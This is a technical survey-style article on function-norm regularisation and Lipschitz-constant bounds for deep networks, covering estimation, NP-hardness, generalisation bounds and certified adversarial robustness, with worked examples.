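# Function-norm regularisation of deep networks and the Lipschitz evidence on robustness and generalisation

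## The quantities a regulariser can control in a network

Function-norm regularisation discourages a deep neural network from producing large outputs. It adds to the usual measure of training error an estimate of the outputs' average size over a chosen distribution of inputs. Rannen Triki and Blaschko (2016), in *Stochastic Function Norm Regularization of Deep Networks*, proposed it for problems with few labelled examples, such as medical imaging, where deep networks tend to fit the training set closely and do badly on other data. A larger family of methods limits how fast the outputs change when the input changes. Researchers have hoped that both approaches would improve accuracy on unfamiliar data and make networks less vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input.

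### A classifier and its training objective

A classifier here is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ of $d$ numbers (an image, for example) and returns $C$ raw scores, called logits, one per class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The margin at $x$ is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

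Training adjusts the network's weights to make an average loss small. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write for an input with correct class $y$ as

$$\ell(f(x),y)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}\exp\big(f_i(x)-f_y(x)\big)\Big).$$

This formula depends only on differences between logits, and the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as those differences grow. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore lower its loss by doubling all its logits.

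The quantity one would like to minimise is the risk $\mathcal{R}(f)$, the expected loss over the true distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody has access to that distribution, so training minimises the empirical risk, the average over $n$ examples:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(f)=\frac{\ell(f(x_1),y_1)+\dots+\ell(f(x_n),y_n)}{n}.$$

The difference $\mathcal{R}(f)-\hat{\mathcal{R}}(f)$ is the generalisation gap. A bad classifier can have a small gap. For example, a network that returns zero for every input is useless, but its loss is $\log C$ everywhere, so its gap is exactly zero.

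Regularisation is any change to training that favours simpler functions in the hope of narrowing the gap without giving up too much fit. Its classical form adds a penalty:

$$\min_f\ \hat{\mathcal{R}}(f)+\lambda\,\Omega(f),$$

where $\Omega$ measures complexity and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Weight decay, the oldest such penalty for networks, uses the sum of the squared weights. Two other common techniques add no explicit penalty. Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one of them. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, which injects some randomness as a side effect. Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017), in *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks*, the fuller sequel to the 2016 paper, took all three as the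 methods to beat.

### Weights, size and slope

Weight decay acts on the numbers that encode the function. If the weights are $w_1,\dots,w_k$, its penalty is

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j^2.$$

A function norm measures the size of the function itself, however the weights happen to encode it. The version that matters here is the weighted L2 function norm, the square root of the average squared length of the output over inputs from a sampling distribution $Q$:

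$$\|f\|_{2,Q}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\|f(z)\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}\approx\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|f(z_j)\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

A training run can compute the right-hand side by drawing $m$ inputs from $Q$, running the network on them and averaging the results. This requires no labels, which was much of the appeal for Rannen Triki and Blaschko, since an unlabelled medical scan costs far less than one an expert has annotated. $Q$ may be the distribution of the data or an artificial one. Inputs that $Q$ never produces contribute nothing to the norm, so the penalty constrains the network's behaviour on them only indirectly, through its effect on the inputs $Q$ does produce.

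The slope of the function is a third target. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{u\neq v}\frac{\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2}{\|u-v\|_2}.$$

Restricting $u$ and $v$ to a ball around one input $x_0$ gives the local Lipschitz constant at $x_0$. For a differentiable function with a single output, the global constant equals the largest norm of its gradient over all inputs (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). Their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, also notes that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for general networks, so practical methods use upper bounds or a gradient penalty, which penalises the network's derivative only at sampled inputs. Upper bounds on the global constant are often too loose to describe how the network behaves near real data. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified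 Robustness* (2025) gives this as the reason for working with local constants, although those are also intractable to compute exactly.

The function norm is an average over inputs, while the Lipschitz constant is a worst case. The norm can therefore stay small even when the function behaves badly on a rare set of inputs, and an adversary can choose those inputs deliberately.

### A network with two units

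A network small enough to do by hand separates the three quantities. It has one input, one output and two hidden units with the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The graph is flat at zero for negative $x$, climbs with slope 2 to a height of 2 at $x=1$, then descends with slope $-1$, crossing zero at $x=3$. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and 1 and the weights out of them are 2 and $-3$, so the squared weight norm is $1+1+4+9=15$. (This count leaves out the biases, the constants added inside each unit, as weight decay often does.)

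Let $Q$ be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 2. Then

$$\|f\|_{2,Q}^2=\frac12\left(\int_0^1(2x)^2\,dx+\int_1^2(3-x)^2\,dx\right)=\frac12\left(\frac43+\frac73\right)=\frac{11}{6},$$

and the weighted L2 norm is about 1.35. Sampling gets somewhere near this. Four draws at 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 give outputs of 0.4, 1.8, 1.9 and 1.4, and an estimate of 1.50. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which is 2. Within a distance of 0.25 of $x=1.5$ the local constant is only 1, because the steep piece of the graph lies outside that neighbourhood.

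Now rescale the layers. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so one can multiply everything going into the hidden units by 10 and divide the outgoing weights by 10:

$$f(x)=0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)-0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x-10).$$

The outputs, the function norm and the Lipschitz constant are all unchanged, but the squared weight norm has risen from 15 to 200.13. The last column of the table shows the effect of instead adding a constant 10 to the original network's output.

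| | Original | Layers rescaled | Original plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weight norm (without biases) | 15 | 200.13 | 15 |
| Weighted L2 norm on [0, 2] | 1.35 | 1.35 | 11.26 |
| Lipschitz constant | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Rescaling can also make weight decay appear to simplify a network when the function hasn't changed. Scaling each hidden unit by its own factor lowers the weight penalty from 15 to 10 without changing any output. Rannen Triki and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to show that the weight norm is not a norm of the function. The constant shift multiplies the size of the function by about eight without changing its slope, so a penalty on size and a penalty on slope would rank these networks differently.

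A popular stand-in for the Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Here the product is $\sqrt2\times\sqrt{13}\approx5.1$, both before and after rescaling. This is a valid upper bound on the true value of 2, but it is loose even with only two units.

### Adversarial examples and two kinds of accuracy

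An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it, although a person would see little or no difference. If $\delta$ is the change to the input, its $\ell_2$ size is $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$ and its $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest single $|\delta_i|$. A change of 0.03 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.03 but $\ell_2$ size about 1.66. Melis and colleagues consider only $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, as is customary in their branch of the field, while Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, derive their guarantees in $\ell_2$, so percentages from the two settings are not comparable.

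The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a small step in a direction that raises the loss and, if the result leaves the allowed set of perturbations, projects it back to the nearest allowed point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a training method. They replaced the ordinary objective with

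$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $S$ for the allowed perturbations. Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum by running PGD on each training example and then updates the weights on the perturbed version. Their best network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%. The method controls the loss at attacked inputs. It sets no explicit limit on either the size or the slope of the function, which makes it a useful comparison for penalties that do.

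Adversarial accuracy is a network's accuracy under a given attack. It is only an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD is hard to improve on. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This evidence concerns attacks that follow gradients, and they acknowledged that such attacks could miss isolated points with higher loss.

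Certified accuracy counts only the inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no perturbation of a given size changes the answer. The Lipschitz constant supplies one such proof. Moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the vector of logits by at most $Lr$, where $L=\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. The most damaging way to spend that movement is to lower the correct logit and raise its nearest rival equally, which shrinks the margin $M$ by $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The prediction therefore holds for every perturbation of $\ell_2$ size below

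$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

which is the radius Lai and colleagues certify. Other certificates work differently. Melis and colleagues, for instance, use one that pushes an interval around the input through the network layer by layer and checks the range of logits that comes out.

The radius a certificate guarantees can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. Suppose the output of the two-unit network is the gap between two classes, with a positive value meaning the first class. The $\sqrt2$ is then unnecessary, since $f$ is already the margin. At $x=1.5$ the gap is 1.5 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, so the guarantee covers perturbations smaller than 0.75. But the gap reaches zero only at $x=0$ and $x=3$, each 1.5 away. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under adversarial attack, which can be far apart. A certificate also doesn't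 show that a prediction is correct. *Position* (2025), a critique of the security claims made for certified models, points out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, so an adversarial example can have one too. Experiments use the true labels to exclude wrong predictions from the count, but a deployed system doesn't have those labels.

The radius formula also shows that slope matters for robustness only relative to the margin. Dividing every output of the two-unit network by 10 changes no predictions. The function norm falls to 0.135 and the Lipschitz constant to 0.2, but the gap at $x=1.5$ shrinks by the same factor, so the guaranteed radius is still 0.75. A lower penalty is therefore not by itself evidence of greater robustness.

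We can use the experiments to examine whether controlling the size or slope of a network's function improves its accuracy on new data, and whether it reduces the network's sensitivity to perturbed inputs, as measured by adversarial or certified accuracy. Controlling the slope is commonly expected to do both. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports the belief that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants resist attack better, and cites work relating the constant to generalisation. But the two goals can conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a distribution with one robust feature and many fragile ones, each only weakly correlated with the label. Averaging the fragile features gives high accuracy on ordinary data, but any adversarially robust classifier has to ignore them and is therefore less accurate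 on that data.

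## The case for penalising the size of the network's function

Statistical learning theory explains good performance on new data by the limited set of functions from which training could have chosen. Rannen Triki and Blaschko start from a classical guarantee of this type. With high probability,

$$\mathcal{R}(f)\le\hat{\mathcal{R}}(f)+\frac{g(h)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $g$ is an increasing function and $h$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the set of functions can split into two classes in every possible way. For networks with sigmoid activations the VC dimension can grow as the square of the number of weights, and some popular image classifiers of the time had more than 110 million weights. With a few hundred labelled scans the guarantee is worthless unless something shrinks the set.

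Kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, directly limit the complexity of the function they learn. They choose a function from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose norm bounds how fast the function can vary, and add that norm to the training objective. Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko credit the better theoretical understanding of kernel methods to this combination of a well-defined set of functions and a clear measure of complexity, in the first version of their 2017 paper, *Stochastic Weighted Function Norm Regularization*. Deep networks have neither. Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation act on the weights or the training procedure, so any effect they have on the function's complexity is indirect. The proposal is to regularise networks as kernel methods do, with a norm of the function itself.

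### What weight decay measures

A norm must be zero for the zero function and for no other. It must also double when the function doubles, and obey the triangle inequality $\|f+g\|\le\|f\|+\|g\|$. Rannen Triki and colleagues show that the weight norm fails the first requirement. In a network without biases, setting every weight in one layer to zero makes the output zero for every input, whatever the other layers' weights are. The two-unit network, for example, computes the zero function when both outgoing weights are zero, but its squared weight norm is still 2.

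A true function norm also defines a distance between two networks, the norm of the difference between their outputs. Rannen Triki's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Function Norms for Neural Networks*, uses this distance to compress networks and to preserve a network's performance on old tasks while it learns new ones. Distances between weights are poorly suited to this because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

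All this is true of individual sets of weights, but weight decay acts on weights that training has optimised. At a minimum of the regularised objective, a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights must have equal norm, because otherwise rescaling them would lower the penalty without changing the fit. The badly scaled encodings in the counterexamples are therefore not minima of this objective. A fairer test uses the smallest weight norm among all encodings of a given function, because that value depends only on the function.

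Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked it out for networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of unlimited width. With the biases unpenalised, the cost of representing $f$ is

$$\max\left(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\ \big|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)\big|\right).$$

The integral adds up every change in slope. The two-unit network changes slope by 2 at $x=0$ and by 3 at $x=1$, so the integral is 5, while the other term is 1. The formula therefore gives 5. This is half of 10, the lowest squared weight norm that rescaling could reach in the earlier example, because the formula counts half the sum of squares.

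In this setting, therefore, weight decay penalises how much the function bends, but not a constant shift of its output. Among the functions that pass through a given set of points, a linear spline, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, has the smallest penalty. Minimising the weighted L2 norm would instead lead towards a function that is zero almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training input. Such a function passes through every point, and its norm can be arbitrarily close to zero. The spline is obviously a better guess at what happens between the points.

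Mathematicians have extended this analysis of weight decay to networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs, and have characterised which functions have a finite penalty. For deeper networks, the corresponding theory works with compositions of such functions, and the penalty is much harder to determine from the function, so the original objection to weight decay still mostly holds. But weight decay does measure something about the function in the simpler networks, so the case for the function norm needs a reason to think that penalising size is better than penalising bending.

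### Why the exact norm is hard to compute

Kernel methods can compute their norm exactly from the training data. Rannen Triki and colleagues prove that computing a deep network's unweighted L2 norm from its weights is NP-hard, so we should not expect to do the same for deep networks. Their first proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic problem, as a network.

A 3-SAT formula has several clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and each statement is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses at once. An efficient method for 3-SAT would give efficient methods for every problem in the large class NP, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The building block of the proof is a tent of height 1 and half-width $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$,

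$$f_0(x)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\varepsilon)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon)\Big),$$

which equals 1 at zero and vanishes further than $\varepsilon$ from it. The network has one input coordinate per variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false.

1. The first hidden layer evaluates the statements. A plain variable gets a tent centred at 1, and a negated variable gets a tent centred at 0.
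2. The second hidden layer evaluates the clauses. It adds the three statement values in each clause and applies tents centred at 1, 2 and 3, so the result is 1 when one, two or three of the statements are true.
3. The third hidden layer adds up the values of the $c$ clauses and applies a tent centred at $c$, which responds only if every clause is close to 1.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs 1 at the corresponding corner of the unit cube. ReLU networks are continuous, so the output is also positive in a small region around that corner, which makes the norm positive.

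Suppose instead that no assignment satisfies every clause. We can divide the input space into cells by whether each coordinate is above or below one half. Each cell corresponds to one assignment, which makes at least one clause false. Because the tents are narrower than one half, all three statements in that clause have value zero throughout the cell. The clause values then sum to at most $c-1$, which lies outside the last tent, so the output is zero. This holds in every cell, so the norm is zero. Anyone who could compute the norm could therefore solve 3-SAT. When some variables don't matter, the positive region can stretch to infinity, which would make the norm infinite, so an extra layer trims it. The argument only uses whether the norm is zero, so it covers every function norm.

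The hardness result concerns the worst case and relies on an unusual network. Working back through the tents shows that, for a formula with ten variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, the output is positive only where every coordinate lies within $\varepsilon^3<\tfrac18$ of its correct value. This region fills less than a billionth of the unit cube, so a sampled estimate over the cube would almost certainly be zero. That estimate would wrongly imply that the formula is unsatisfiable, but it would be within 0.0001 of the true norm. Sampling avoids the hardness result by allowing a small error, and a regulariser does not need more accuracy than that.

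The proof above needs four layers, three hidden and one output. *Function Norms for Neural Networks* (Rannen-Triki, Berman and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper with Vladimir Kolmogorov as an additional author, reduces this to three and reports a fundamental difference between shallow and deep networks. The 2020 thesis, which has the same main title, derives the three-layer result from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

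A more recent result quickly shows why three layers are enough. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study the problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever positive, which is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a network with two hidden layers that is zero everywhere exactly when the original is never positive.

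The zero test is easy, however, for a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU on the output. Each hidden unit bends the function along a flat boundary, and bends along different boundaries can't cancel. One can therefore group the units by boundary, check that the bends in each group cancel, and check that the remaining linear function is zero. Even the norm is manageable for such a network when $Q$ is Gaussian, because its square is a sum of two-dimensional integrals, one for each pair of hidden units.

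The contrast depends on fine details of the set-up, though. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that the zero test is NP-hard with just three hidden units if the inputs are all 0 or 1 and the output goes through a ReLU. Hardness is also no reason to prefer penalising size over slope, or the reverse. Froese and colleagues note that computing the L2 Lipschitz constant is already NP-hard with one hidden layer. For networks with $\ell$ layers, $d$ inputs and at most $n$ units per layer, they compute both the Lipschitz constant and the zero test by enumeration, in roughly $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps. With three layers of width 100 and ten inputs, that is about $10^{40}$ steps. The practical advantage of the weighted function norm is that random samples can estimate an average but can easily miss the steepest slope.

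### Estimating the norm during training

The estimator from the previous section averages $\|f(z_j)\|_2^2$ over $m$ draws from $Q$. For a fixed network, it is an unbiased estimate of the squared norm with standard error $s/\sqrt m$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the squared output under $Q$. The two-unit network has $s\approx1.16$ on the interval from 0 to 2, so the standard error is 0.58 with four draws and 0.012 with 10,000. The number of input dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but $s$ can be very large if the output is concentrated in rare peaks.

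The estimate is unbiased only if the sampled inputs are independent of the weights. Training inputs are not, because the weights have adapted to them, so Rannen Triki and colleagues ask for samples from outside the training set. A pool of unlabelled images is independent of the weights at the start of training, but less so after many passes through it.

The training objective is then

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\|f_w(z_j)\|_2^2.$$

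The 2016 algorithm implements the function-norm penalty with two copies of the network that share their weights. One copy ends in the loss function and processes labelled examples in the usual way. The other, which has no loss layer, runs the regularisation samples forward and starts the backward pass from its outputs, because the derivative of $\|f\|_2^2$ with respect to $f$ is $2f$. The algorithm scales the resulting gradient by $\lambda$ and adds it to the gradient of the loss.

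The penalty requires one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass over the regularisation samples, which takes little computation per sample but can add up. Rannen Triki and Blaschko divide each batch between labelled and unlabelled data in proportion to the size of each pool. In their experiment with 600 labelled digits and 59,400 unlabelled ones, a batch of 100 would contain a single labelled example, so nearly all the computation would go into the penalty.

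A two-class example shows what the penalty does to an individual prediction. Suppose that the logits are $M/2$ for the correct class and $-M/2$ for the other, and that the penalty applies to the same input as the loss. The combined objective is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-M}\big)+\frac{\lambda M^2}{2}.$$

Without the penalty, a larger margin $M$ always lowers the cross-entropy. The penalty limits how confident the network should be. With $\lambda=0.1$ the best margin is about 1.63, which gives the correct class a probability of 84%, and with $\lambda=0.01$ it is about 3.36, which gives 97%. The penalty also removes any constant shared by all the logits, although such a constant affects neither the prediction nor the cross-entropy. Some of the fall in a network's function norm during training may therefore come only from removing this constant.

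### Choosing the sampling distribution

The natural choice for $Q$ is the data distribution. Rannen Triki and Blaschko sample from it by treating the part of MNIST or CIFAR-10 that they don't train on as unlabelled data. The penalty then applies to the kind of input the network will receive, and requires only unlabelled examples. Even these can be scarce in medical imaging, where collecting scans is expensive.

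Gaussian noise is easy to generate in unlimited quantities and is independent of the training set. However, a 32-by-32 colour image of standard Gaussian noise is pure static, and its distance from the origin is about 55 units, varying little between draws. The penalty would measure the size of the network's output on static and limit its outputs on photographs only indirectly.

A generative model is a compromise between the two. When no independent samples are available, Rannen Triki and colleagues recommend fitting a variational autoencoder to the training data. This network learns to compress each input to a few numbers and rebuild it, so that feeding random numbers to the rebuilding half produces new inputs. Fresh draws then give an unbiased estimate of the norm under the model's own distribution. The weak point is the model, since an autoencoder trained on 100 images has only those 100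 from which to learn what images look like. A good $Q$ is therefore hardest to get when training data are scarce, which is also when the method most needs one.

Their 2017 theory also sets conflicting requirements for $Q$. The proof that training converges requires the ratio of the density of $Q$ to that of the data to be bounded wherever there is data. The generalisation result requires the density of $Q$ to exceed some positive minimum over the whole input domain, including regions unlike the data. Samples from a $Q$ spread evenly over a space of thousands of dimensions will rarely resemble photographs.

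### Sampling where the output is large

Rannen Triki and Blaschko also tried to approximate the unweighted norm, the integral of $\|f(x)\|_2^2$ over the input domain. Uniform sampling works badly in high dimensions, so they used slice sampling to draw inputs with probability density proportional to $\|f(x)\|_2^2$. From a current input $x_0$, the sampler picks a random height between zero and $\|f(x_0)\|_2^2$, looks for a box around $x_0$ in which $\|f(x)\|_2^2$ stays above that height, and draws the next input from the box. After many steps the samples concentrate where the output is large. The 2016 algorithm then averages $\|f(x_i)\|_2^2$ over these samples.

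That average isn't an estimate of the L2 norm. With density $\tilde p(x)=\|f(x)\|_2^2/\int\|f\|_2^2$, its expected value is

$$\int\|f(x)\|_2^2\,\tilde p(x)\,dx=\frac{\int\|f(x)\|_2^4\,dx}{\int\|f(x)\|_2^2\,dx}.$$

For the two-unit network on the interval from 0 to 2, the ratio is $9.4/3.67\approx2.56$, while the integral it should approximate is 3.67 and the average squared output is 1.83. Rescaling the ratio would not fix this in general, because a function that equals 1 on some region and 0 elsewhere has a ratio of 1 however large the region is. The ratio depends mainly on how high the output rises and only slightly on how much of the input space is affected.

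Rannen Triki and Blaschko noticed part of the problem, that the normalising factor is itself the integral they want. In a footnote they promise a proof that the expression is a norm. No such proof is possible, because the square root of the ratio violates the triangle inequality. Let $f$ equal 10 on an interval of length 0.001, 1 on a separate interval of length 1, and 0 elsewhere. Let $g$ equal $-1$ on the longer interval and 0 elsewhere. The root of the ratio is about 3.16 for $f$ and 1 for $g$, but 10 for $f+g$, which is more than the two values combined. Networks can approximate these step functions as closely as one wants, so the inequality fails for networks too.

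What the training step does is easier to justify than the formula. Backpropagation treats the sampled inputs as fixed and ignores the dependence of their density on the weights. Its expected gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\int\|f\|_2^2\,\nabla_w\|f\|_2^2\,dx}{\int\|f\|_2^2\,dx}=\frac{\nabla_w\int\|f\|_2^4\,dx}{2\int\|f\|_2^2\,dx},$$

which points along the gradient of the fourth power of the L4 norm. That is a genuine function norm, and one that puts much more weight on peaks than the L2 norm does. The slice-sampling results in the 2016 paper are best read as results for this penalty, over whatever bounded region the sampler explored. (ReLU networks usually grow without limit far from the origin, so on an unbounded domain the sampling density wouldn't exist.)

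### The generalisation bound

The theoretical claim for the penalty is that a small function norm guarantees a small generalisation gap. Rannen Triki and colleagues offered two different arguments for it. The version of October 2017 relies on uniform stability. A training method is $\beta$-stable if removing any one example changes the loss on any input by at most $\beta$. Stability suits the purpose because it describes the whole training procedure and so allows the final function to depend on the data. If the loss is at most $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ an existing theorem gives

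$$\mathcal{R}(f)\le\hat{\mathcal{R}}(f)+2\beta+(4n\beta+C)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the function-norm penalty, they derive a $\beta$ proportional to $1/(\lambda n)$, which makes the gap shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. The result assumes that the set of available functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. They acknowledge that deep networks don't satisfy this assumption and test the theory on kernelised logistic regression instead.

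The derivation has a gap even in the convex case. One step bounds a function's value at any point by the integral of its absolute value over the domain. The tent from the hardness proof is a counterexample, since with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it reaches 1 while its integral is 0.1. For the finite-dimensional sets of functions that kernel methods use, adding some constant factor to the bound could repair the step. But that constant may grow with the number of training examples, and the $n^{-1/2}$ rate requires that it not grow.

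The revision of June 2018 has a bound intended for networks. It involves a limit $A$ on the mean of the squared output under $Q$ (the squared function norm), a limit $B$ on its spread, and a divergence that measures how far the true input distribution $P$ departs from $Q$. One can see why all three should appear. If $B$ limits the standard deviation, and $\chi^2$ is the average of $(p/q-1)^2$ under $Q$ for densities $p$ and $q$, then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

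$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\|f(x)\|_2^2\le\sqrt{(A^2+B^2)(1+\chi^2)}.$$

Small outputs on samples from $Q$ therefore imply small average outputs on real data, provided that $Q$ resembles $P$. The penalty lowers $A$ directly.

The 2018 argument goes from small outputs to a small gap in two steps. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, and here it implies that $\|f(z)\|_2^2\le A+B/\sqrt\delta$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. The proof treats this as a limit for every input, and so obtains a maximum value $K$ for the loss. Hoeffding's inequality then says that the average loss over $n$ examples lies within

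$$K\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its expected value, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Neither step holds as used. The exceptional inputs that Chebyshev's inequality allows may be rare, but the output and the loss on them can be arbitrarily large. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen without looking at the data, but training chooses the function for its low loss on these $n$ examples.

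A more careful proof could not fix this. Take inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, ten classes and 1,000 labelled examples. A network with 3,000 hidden units can give the correct class's logit a tent of height 10 and half-width one billionth at each training input. Its training loss is about 0.0004. On almost every new input all the logits are zero, so the network assigns every class equal probability and the loss is $\log 10\approx2.3$. Yet the squared output has mean about 0.00007 and standard deviation about 0.06, and narrower tents would bring both arbitrarily close to zero. With $Q=P$ the divergence is also zero. More data doesn't help if the network grows with it. For networks of unrestricted width, no bound that depends only on $A$, $B$, the divergence and $n$ can shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

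Proposition 3 of the revision is meant to connect the bound to training on random batches. It assumes that the sampled penalty stays below a limit on every batch that could occur. This assumption is much stronger than it looks, because the possible batches include ones whose inputs all lie close to the point in the support of $Q$ where the function's output is largest. For a continuous function, it amounts to limiting the output at every input that $Q$ can produce. Such a limit would repair the Chebyshev step on those inputs, but training checks only the batches it draws, and no number of samples can confirm that the limit holds for every possible batch.

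A sound version must account for the selection of the function. The simplest way is to require Hoeffding's inequality to hold for every function the network could represent, which adds the logarithm of their number to $\log(2/\delta)$. For a million 32-bit weights, this logarithm is about 22 million, so the bound is useful only with more than ten million labelled examples. Finer measures of capacity may do better, and so may a stability argument that works for non-convex training. A sound version would also need either a bounded loss, for instance from clipping the logits, or an inequality that tolerates rare large values.

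Adding a limit on the slope would rule out the narrow tents, since a function that can't change quickly can't be large at one point and near zero all around it. But this helps less in high dimensions. Under a uniform $Q$ in $d$ dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can peak at no more than a constant times $(L^d\|f\|_{2,Q}^2)^{1/(d+2)}$, away from the edges of the domain. For a 32-by-32 colour image, reducing the squared norm a thousandfold lowers this bound by only about 0.2%.

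## The case for bounding the network's slope through its weights

Bounding a network's slope through its weights requires no samples. Each layer's weight matrix determines the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a vector, and the product of these factors is an upper bound on the whole network's slope at every input. Training can then keep this bound low.

### The product bound

Take a network that alternates weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$ with ReLU activations, feed it two inputs $u$ and $v$, and follow the distance between them.

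1. The first layer computes $W_1u+b_1$ and $W_1v+b_1$. The biases cancel in the difference, so the new distance is the length of $W_1(u-v)$, which is at most $\|W_1\|_2\,\|u-v\|_2$, where $\|W_1\|_2$ is the spectral norm.
2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so applying it to each coordinate cannot increase the distance.
3. Every later layer does the same, multiplying the distance by at most its own spectral norm.

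The result is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\|W_K\|_2\times\dots\times\|W_1\|_2.$$

This is exact only when the direction that one layer stretches most arrives at the next layer as the direction that it, too, stretches most. The bound can be very loose when the layers are badly aligned. Consider two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

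Both spectral norms are 10, so the bound is 100. But the second layer shrinks exactly what the first layer stretched, so the network computes $f(x_1,x_2)=(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

Rescaling the two hidden units would turn both matrices into the identity and lower the bound to 1 without changing any output. The product therefore depends on how the weights encode the function, which was also the original objection to weight decay. Rescaling doesn't always help this much. For the two-unit network of the first section, the best rescaling lowers the product only from 5.1 to 5, while the true constant is 2.

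### The guarantee

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between any two logits by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The certified radius from the first section, $M/(\sqrt2L)$ for a margin of $M$, therefore covers every rival class.

At the input $(3,1)$, the badly aligned network has logits 3 and 1, so the margin is 2. With the true constant of 1, the guaranteed radius is $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$. This is the exact distance to the decision boundary, since moving to $(2,2)$ produces a tie. With the product bound of 100, the guaranteed radius is 0.014. Any upper bound on $L$ gives a valid certificate, but overestimating $L$ by some factor divides the radius by that factor.

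*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) derives a similar guarantee for the loss. Cross-entropy changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the change in the logits, so a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the average loss by at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, this bound is 0.71 if $L=1$ and 71 if $L=100$. The second bound is too loose to be useful, because a network that gives ten classes equal logits has a loss of only 2.3.

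### Why not use the exact slope?

Computing the true Lipschitz constant would avoid the looseness, but Scaman and Virmaux prove in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that this is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. When such a network has one output, its gradient at an input is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each active hidden unit. If every combination of active units occurs at some input, finding the steepest slope means finding the subset of vectors with the longest sum.

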